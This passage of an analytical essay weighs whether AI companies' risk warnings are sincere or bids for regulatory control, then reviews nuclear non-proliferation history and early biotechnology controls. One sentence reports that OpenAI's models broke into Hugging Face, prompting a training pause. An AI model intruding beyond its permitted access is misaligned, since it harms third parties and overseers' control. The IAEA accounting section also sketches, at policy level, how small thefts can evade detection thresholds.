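The AI companies' motives matter less because many of the warnings come from outside the companies. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for years before Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That year he and Bengio signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it too, but so did hundreds of academics. Much of the evidence on hacking comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models.

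Critics reply that such people may depend on donors with a stake in the outcome. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". The Alpena News column points out that he had worked there for at most four months, and had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The first three accounts to spread his message belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, another investor. Erickson concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the campaign to regulate it.

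Readers should know about those connections, but they don't show that the investors put money into Anthropic before they began to worry about AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so they may have invested because they were worried. Coxon's warning also condemned Anthropic, so it would be an odd way to promote the company.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes a letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and presents it as a sign that Anthropic's main worry is spreading among its competitors. Their support counts for less than support from outsiders, since they might also gain from rules that protect established firms.

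### Advertising, distraction and exclusive clubs

Some scholars who study the harm AI already does make a different accusation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who rejected it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" directed attention to imaginary digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says existing harms are "real and present" and result from the acts of people and companies. Unlike Andreessen, the four scholars wanted more regulation, but they wanted it to focus on transparency, accountability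 and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell added that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that the Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors, and that Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways talk of extinction can help a company. It makes the product sound powerful, attracts ambitious recruits and persuades investors that the opportunity is enormous. Executives can also ask for rules about a distant catastrophe while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance or pay. None of this requires lying, and well-meaning academics may serve corporate interests by accident.

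*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) criticises all sides. It compares one text by a group that warns of extinction, one by Andreessen and one by Gebru's institute. It concludes that the first approach favours central control by experts, the second rejects regulation, and some scholars of present harms come close to treating reform as futile. With only one text from each camp, the comparison can show how the arguments differ but not how much any of them has influenced governments.

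*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a direct test of the claim about distraction, in which Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. The test doesn't show whether funders and regulators, who have limited budgets, behave the same way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether fear caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and their money then made people worry about faster development.

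The two concerns can also coexist. VentureBeat quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, whose working group agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Nelson, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk.

Other governments worry more about being left out than about the dangers that frighten Americans. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. His government had an obvious interest in saying so, because American export controls limit the chips its companies can buy. But friendly countries have similar worries. Kahn reports that Britain began to assess the economic damage it would suffer without American frontier models, partly because of the restrictions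 on foreign users in June 2026. Supporters of control can offer such countries a share in the benefits, as Belfield's proposed agency would, but a country that needs another's permission can still lose access. It could reasonably object to that dependence even if every warning about AI were true and sincere.

### Four claims in one charge

The accusation that a warning is a bid for control usually combines four claims. Its main proponents don't all make the same ones.

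| Critic | The danger is false | The speaker is insincere | The speaker profits | The remedy is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Yes | Company heads, yes; some campaigners, no | Yes | Yes |
| Huang, 2025–26 | Extinction, yes; cyberattacks, no | Hints at it | Yes | Yes |
| Altman, April 2026 | Not entirely | Hints at it | Yes | Yes, if a few people keep control |
| Sacks, August 2026 | Not entirely | Implies it | Yes | Yes |
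| Gebru and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, for powerful digital minds | Doesn't say | Mitchell says so of the letter's backers | Wants different rules |

People can profit from warning about a real danger. A roofer, for example, makes money by telling people that their roofs leak, and some of them do. Profit doesn't show that a warning is insincere, because people often go into a business they already believe in. Even an insincere warning can be true, by accident or because the truth happens to be useful.

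Supporters of control can make the opposite mistakes: treating Coxon's evident sincerity as proof that he is right about the danger, and treating a real danger as justification for every rule proposed in response. Andreessen recognized the second mistake when he wrote that bootleggers can exploit Baptists who are right.

The same reasoning applies to opponents of control. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed the July letter in defence of open models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* calls signing it "a selfish act" that also happens to be good for customers. Anyone who doesn't think selfishness discredits that letter can't use it to discredit Amodei's essays.

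### When the speaker's interest is fair evidence

A speaker's vested interest affects how much a warning should change anyone's mind. The warning should persuade people only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A tester with no stake in the result would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. The alarm is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:1, and the probability to 50 per cent. A company that benefits from alarm might raise it 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to about 14 per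 cent.

A vested interest can therefore make a warning almost worthless, but it can't normally turn the warning into evidence of safety. A vested interest weakens reassurance too. Huang would probably call fears of AI exaggerated even if they weren't, so his doing so should reassure people only slightly. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Huang's admission about Chinese hackers or Altman's about legitimate concerns, deserve more weight.

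Motive matters most when nobody else can check the facts. When Altman spoke in April, the public had little besides Anthropic's word about Mythos, so suspicion was reasonable. Once independent testers have examined a model, their results are much better evidence of its abilities than guesses about its maker's motives. Nobody can test a proposed law this way before it passes, so the proposer's interest is a good reason to read the thresholds and exemptions closely and to ask what is missing, as Erickson did with liability.

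Warnings about AI may also hurt the companies that issue them. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Sacks blamed AI companies' chief executives for the popularity of Bernie Sanders's bill to give the government half of each company. Baker worries that public hostility hurts AI companies' business. Both may be right that fear harms the industry and that it helps Anthropic obtain favourable rules, but to show that Anthropic gains overall, they would have to subtract the harm from the benefit.

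Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, observes that Amodei once predicted AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs but now calls it a multiplier of output, and that Altman has softened his message too. The timing also suggests the charge is wrong, because if fear attracted investors, both men would have reason to keep up their warnings as the share sales approach. The change could be a reason to suspect them of understating the risks rather than exaggerating them.

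### How a true warning can manipulate

A salesman who truthfully tells a family that their tap water contains lead, and sells them a filter, has done them a service. But if he knows that the council replaces lead pipes for free and doesn't tell them, he has manipulated them. Everything he said was true, but he relied on their not knowing about a better remedy.

An AI company could do the same by presenting a guess as a near certainty, concealing what it stands to gain, or insisting on a decision before anybody has time to check. It could also describe a real danger and imply that its own product, or the law it prefers, is the only protection. Altman accuses Anthropic of this last tactic in his story of the bomb shelter. To prove it, he would need to show that Anthropic knew of a cheaper defence and hid it, or chose customers for their money when others needed protection more urgently. A warning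 is not manipulative just because it stirs strong feelings, since some dangers ought to frighten people.

In his own defence, Amodei argues that honesty is the right policy and doesn't reduce public trust in the industry. He thinks ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that only real benefits, such as curing cancer, will change their minds. He says the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet produced those benefits.

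### What happened after earlier warnings

People who accuse AI companies of raising false alarms often begin with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It instead published a version with less than a tenth as many parameters. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, helped build the model.

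In August two Brown University graduates built a model the same size as the full GPT-2 with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 wrote poorly by later standards. The fears about that model were mistaken, although criminals and propagandists do use its successors for the purposes OpenAI listed.

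The episode is mixed evidence of a bid for control. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It didn't ask for any law, and after nine months it gave the model away. But the announcement brought the company a great deal of publicity, and in 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access instead, citing both safety and the need for revenue. Withholding a model as a precaution had become compatible with making money from it, which is a fair reason to look harder at later precautions.

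The AI Security Institute's tests have supported the claim about Mythos Preview's ability. The warning about damage is harder to judge, because the rise in attacks since September has come mainly from cheap open models and well-known weaknesses. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that the warning was a false alarm, or that it led defenders to repair the worst flaws. Comparing organisations that patched promptly with similar ones that didn't would help to distinguish these explanations.

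Altman's record doesn't fit well with the theory that warnings are marketing. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to advertise at the time. Ten years later, according to Platformer, he compared the work to the Manhattan Project. Meanwhile, OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047 and for a weaker EU AI Act, whereas a bootlegger in Andreessen's theory would lobby for regulation.

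When Altman mocked Anthropic's restrictions in April 2026, he also said that OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). By August, OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks because its models had broken into Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Stopping those runs would be expensive, which makes it less likely that OpenAI did so for marketing.

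## What nuclear controls achieved and what they cost

Governments have tried for eighty years to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Nine countries have them, far fewer than many people once feared, though political scientists disagree about how much credit the controls deserve. The controls also had drawbacks, including for countries that never wanted a bomb. Amodei, who compares powerful AI to nuclear material, and Huang, who calls the comparison lunacy, both assume that nuclear controls worked well where they applied.

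### From state monopoly to private licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 combined control with extreme concentration. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of nearly all the plants that produced it. No private company could own a power reactor.

The act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making nuclear weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, unlike ordinary government information, it did not need an official to classify it. It was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen an official document.

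The United States also kept its nuclear secrets from Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952. They might have done so anyway, but a law meant to keep the United States the only nuclear power gave them another reason. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, had already tested a bomb in 1949.

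Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors in 1954, when a second Atomic Energy Act let companies own them under licence from the commission. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Reactor ownership therefore became less concentrated while the government kept control. However, the commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics doubted that it could do both fairly. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

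### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a system of international control. David Lilienthal led its expert advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their conclusion that agreements to outlaw the bomb would give "no prospect for security" if they relied only on inspection.

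The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that countries should not own uranium enrichment plants, because inspectors who saw such a plant couldn't tell what its owner meant to do with it. An international authority would own the uranium mines, enrich the uranium and make the plutonium, leaving only safer work, such as research, to individual countries. Enrichment by anybody else would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to show that it was happening.

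President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added punishments and insisted that no country be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each following a working stage of international control. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

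Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to nil on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. That support wasn't enough without the Soviet Union, the country closest to building its own bomb.

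### A weaker agency and an unequal treaty

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that recipients didn't use it for weapons. It owned no mines and ran no enrichment plants. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and turn public attention away from its military side. She notes that the controls that came into force were the ones governments would accept, not the most foolproof ones.

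China's 1964 bomb test made the United States more worried that many other countries would follow, according to *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021). The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

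The treaty is a bargain between these five and everyone else. Lee and Nacht (2020) set out its main terms:

- The five must not help others to get nuclear weapons, and the others must not make or acquire them (Articles I and II).
- The others must accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material (Article III).
- All members will help one another to use nuclear energy peacefully (Article IV).
- The five must negotiate on disarmament (Article VI).

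Any member may leave after giving three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

In May 1974 India exploded a device that contained plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The IAEA's agreements for particular items had banned any military purpose, but since 1975 they have explicitly banned nuclear explosives of every kind.

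The main exporting countries also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed not to sell reactors, nuclear material or certain equipment to countries outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards. In 1992 they added a second list for dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can make centrifuge parts. The rules have no legal force of their own, so each government has to apply them through its own export licences. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, although the group had been founded in response to India's nuclear test.

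### How inspectors count plutonium

The IAEA uses checks called safeguards to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The agency's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb after allowing for waste. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

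The time inspectors have depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days, compared with 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check metal far more often than ordinary reactor fuel.

The counting works like a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

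Suppose a small plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 50 kg. It takes in 400 kg, ships out 392 kg and should therefore have 58 kg left. The inspectors find 52 kg, so 6 kg is missing.

Plutonium can seem to be missing from a processing plant even if nobody has stolen any, because it sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. The IAEA expects a typical error of 1 per cent in such plants, or 4 kg for 400 kg of plutonium. If inspectors want an honest plant to cause a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, they must ignore any shortfall below about 6.6 kg. At that threshold, a theft of 8 kg would trigger the alarm 64 per cent of the time.

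The odds change with the size of the plant and the material it handles. This table uses invented plants, the IAEA's expected errors and the same rate of false alarms.

| Plant | Handled between counts | Typical error | Amount stolen | Chance of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plutonium | 400 kg | 4 kg | 8 kg | 64% |
| Large, plutonium, yearly count | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 8 kg | 6% |
| Large, plutonium, monthly count | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 8 kg in one month | 33% |
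| Fuel factory, highly enriched uranium | 1,000 kg of uranium-235 | 3 kg | 25 kg | Nearly 100% |

A yearly count at the large plutonium plant is almost useless, because a theft would barely raise the chance of an alarm above the 5 per cent expected when nothing has been stolen. Monthly counts help if the thief takes everything at once. But they would also produce at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years without a theft, and a thief could spread the theft out by taking less than a kilogram a month.

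Real plants have had this problem. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports that the size of the Barnwell plant, built in South Carolina in the 1970s, made it hard to meet the IAEA's detection goals. In 2003 it emerged that Japan's Tokai plant was short about 200 kg of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium it had separated. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency blamed poor measurements and remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

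The significant quantity may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that modern designs need far less material and that the thresholds should be about one-eighth of their current level. In the small plant above, a theft of 1 kg would trigger the alarm only 8 per cent of the time.

For these reasons, besides counting, inspectors seal containers, install cameras, compare buildings with their plans and take samples for laboratory analysis. A thief has to defeat all of these as well as the accounts. None of them helps much if a government builds a secret plant somewhere else.

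### Kennedy's forecast and three failures

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

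Kennedy was warning about what would happen if governments failed to act, so his numbers can't prove that their actions limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He may have overestimated how many countries wanted a bomb. But CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

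Iraq came alarmingly close to building a nuclear weapon. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years. Until then they had mainly checked what Iraq declared. The IAEA then began to look for undeclared activity. In 1992 it started requiring countries to report a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access in the countries that sign it.

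The opposite mistake followed in 2003. The IAEA's inspections had improved, and in March it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. No such programme existed, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway, partly on the grounds that it did.

Inspectors were also right about North Korea. In 1992 their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists detection, timeliness and the response to a violation among the things that make such agreements workable. Other countries knew about North Korea's violation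 early enough to act but couldn't agree on a response that stopped it.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round the export controls. He copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network ordered parts from several countries, including Malaysia, where export rules were weaker than in Europe. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed the following February. By then he had been selling for more than a decade. The controls had raised his prices and slowed his deliveries, but buyers could get round them by ordering from whichever country was least careful about its exports.

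### How much credit the controls deserve

Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure, mainly because countries choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb loses little by signing, so members would have built fewer bombs than other countries even if the treaty did nothing. Some governments may have wanted a bomb but joined under pressure, and others may have regretted a predecessor's decision to sign. Researchers can't easily distinguish these governments from ones that never wanted a bomb, because any government that wants one has a reason to hide it.

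Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to join the treaty, then comparing members with non-members that were similarly likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14 per cent. Over ten years, the chances are about 50 per cent and 11 per cent. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, because a hidden difference between the groups would have to be large to reverse the result. But a secret desire for a bomb might be a large enough difference.

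The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives more credit to American pressure. He found, as summarised in Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, that nearly a dozen countries started bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since. From 1976 the United States made military and economic help conditional on countries giving up their nuclear weapons ambitions. South Korea and Taiwan had both begun programmes and faced serious threats, but they depended on the United States and stopped.

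Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why others had judged sanctions a failure. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The other two are the most determined, so they go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find two failures and no successes, and will miss the eight cases in which the threat worked.

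His argument also helps to explain a result that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave little reason to expect. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract inspectors and spies, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

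Cost can't be the main reason countries held back. North Korea and Pakistan built bombs when they were poor, while Germany and Japan, which had American protection, could have afforded bombs but didn't build them. Sweden, which had no formal alliance, worked towards a bomb for years and was already turning away from it when the treaty opened. American protection and a lack of demand probably explain why many of the countries Kennedy worried about never built bombs.

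Alliances and controls also worked together. Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy as a whole, including sanctions, leverage over civilian nuclear programmes and cooperation with the Soviet Union on the treaty. The superpowers were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The treaty gave them a rule to enforce, and safeguards made violations easier to detect.

A study summarised by Rising Powers Initiative found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting programmes but makes those that already have them less likely to abandon them. That fits Miller's account, since governments that start despite the penalties tend to be the most determined.

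### The cost of secrecy

Officials could use the 1946 act's secrecy rules to hide misconduct as well as bomb designs. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff not to release documents about experiments on human beings if doing so might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

The best-known test of the rules came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had pieced together the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb from published material, visits to weapons factories and interviews, without access to secret documents. He wanted to show how much the government concealed from the public. When a small left-wing magazine, *The Progressive*, prepared to print his article, the government sued to stop it, arguing that Morland's conclusions were restricted data even though he had reached them himself.

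In March a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive* from publishing the article. He knew he was restricting the press, but feared that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The lawyers then found that a government library had accidentally put detailed hydrogen bomb reports on its open shelves. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

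No higher court decided whether the government may claim ownership of a private citizen's ideas in this way, so the rule is still law. As far as anyone knows, the article didn't help any country build a hydrogen bomb. Building one requires a working fission bomb to set it off, special materials and extensive testing. The government had suppressed a magazine for six months to protect a secret that the physical controls made less valuable.

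### Five privileged states

Critics objected from the beginning that the treaty made the nuclear powers' advantage permanent. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. After India tested more bombs in 1998, its future foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, accused the five recognised nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid". Those five were telling other countries that weapons they considered essential for their own safety were too dangerous for anyone else.

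The inspections are unequal too. The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept any, while the other members must accept them on all their peaceful nuclear material. All five have volunteered some facilities for inspection. The IAEA says they did so partly to address the fear that inspections would put the other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and SIPRI estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can cite this reduction as evidence that they have partly kept their promise to disarm. However, most of it came from agreements between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War, and SIPRI expects the total to rise again soon. The treaty also has no inspectors to check whether the five are negotiating disarmament in good faith,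 although it has them to check whether countries such as Brazil are making a bomb.

The inequality may still have been worth accepting. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, and the treaty gives it some assurance of that. Waiting for the five nuclear powers to disarm first would have repeated the argument that defeated the Baruch Plan. But the treaty is harder to enforce when one side thinks the other has broken it, particularly since members can leave.

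### Licensing and the reactors nobody built

Some critics blame licensing for the decline of nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and no reactor that a company first applied to build after that began commercial operation until 2023. When regulators changed the safety rules during construction, builders sometimes had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. At 10 per cent interest, a year's delay on a plant that has already cost $2 billion adds $200 million.

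Other causes also contributed. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. American companies had already cancelled dozens of reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules. France also licensed its reactors, but it built more than 50 in about two decades, using a few standard designs and a single state-owned electricity company.

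Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first of which opened in 2023, were built under a streamlined procedure that combined the construction and operating licences. Together they cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate, largely because of unfinished designs, inexperienced suppliers and the builder's bankruptcy. Licensing probably made American reactors more expensive, but removing it would not have saved most of the cancelled projects.

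These licences were mainly meant to prevent accidents, not the spread of weapons. The clearest commercial cost of non-proliferation fell on the owners of the Barnwell plant. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial extraction of plutonium in the United States, hoping that other countries would follow, and the plant never opened. Few countries followed, and France, Britain and Japan continued extracting plutonium.

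### The treaty in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Their last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without a joint statement. The president of the most recent one, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was Do Hung Viet, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under safeguards when they were bombed.

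The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but together they removed specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, had expired in February. In March President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal.

Iran may now leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, a report for China's state news agency, 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) write that the IAEA's board voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider withdrawal. Церковный (2026) reports in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* that members of parliament had registered bills to leave by 23 November, but parliament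 had not passed them.

Some Iranians understandably think that membership in the treaty has made them less safe, since North Korea left and has about 60 warheads, while Iran stayed and was bombed. But withdrawal would end Iran's duty to admit inspectors, and other governments would probably take it as a decision to build a bomb. CSIS says governments that regret joining may stay partly because leaving would reveal their plans to the countries most able to attack them.

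## What controls on biology and chemistry achieved

Nuclear inspectors can keep track of plutonium by weighing it, because nobody can make more without a reactor. Weighing a laboratory's bacteria is of little use, because a milligram that doubles every half hour would, with enough food, become a kilogram in ten hours. Governments therefore control biology mainly through rules on purposes, people, experiments and suppliers. Chemical weapons are easier to count than biological ones because armies need them by the tonne.

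### The pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In 1971 the biologist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory called him in alarm because SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably and might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later.

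In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the pause covered giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance and joining animal virus genes to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have respected it.

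About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded rules. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest level required only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while the highest required air locks, showers, treated exhaust air and microbes that could grow only in the laboratory. Some experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. The participants expected to revise the ratings "upward or downward in the light of future experience".

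The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally followed them voluntarily. Researchers found no unusual hazard, so the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

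Asilomar is therefore a good example of scientists adopting strict rules early and loosening them as they learned more. But it was an easy case, because the participants wanted to continue their research, accidents would have hurt them first, and the danger turned out to be small.

They also left out deliberate misuse. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological warfare, even though he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered microbes for military use. The organisers refused, and Berg substituted a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme, FERMENT, to make weapons with recombinant DNA. Cobb adds that Berg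 seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of genetic engineering, sent a document but had no representative at the conference.

### A weapons treaty without inspectors

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile biological agents except for peaceful purposes, such as producing vaccines. The treaty created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

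The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

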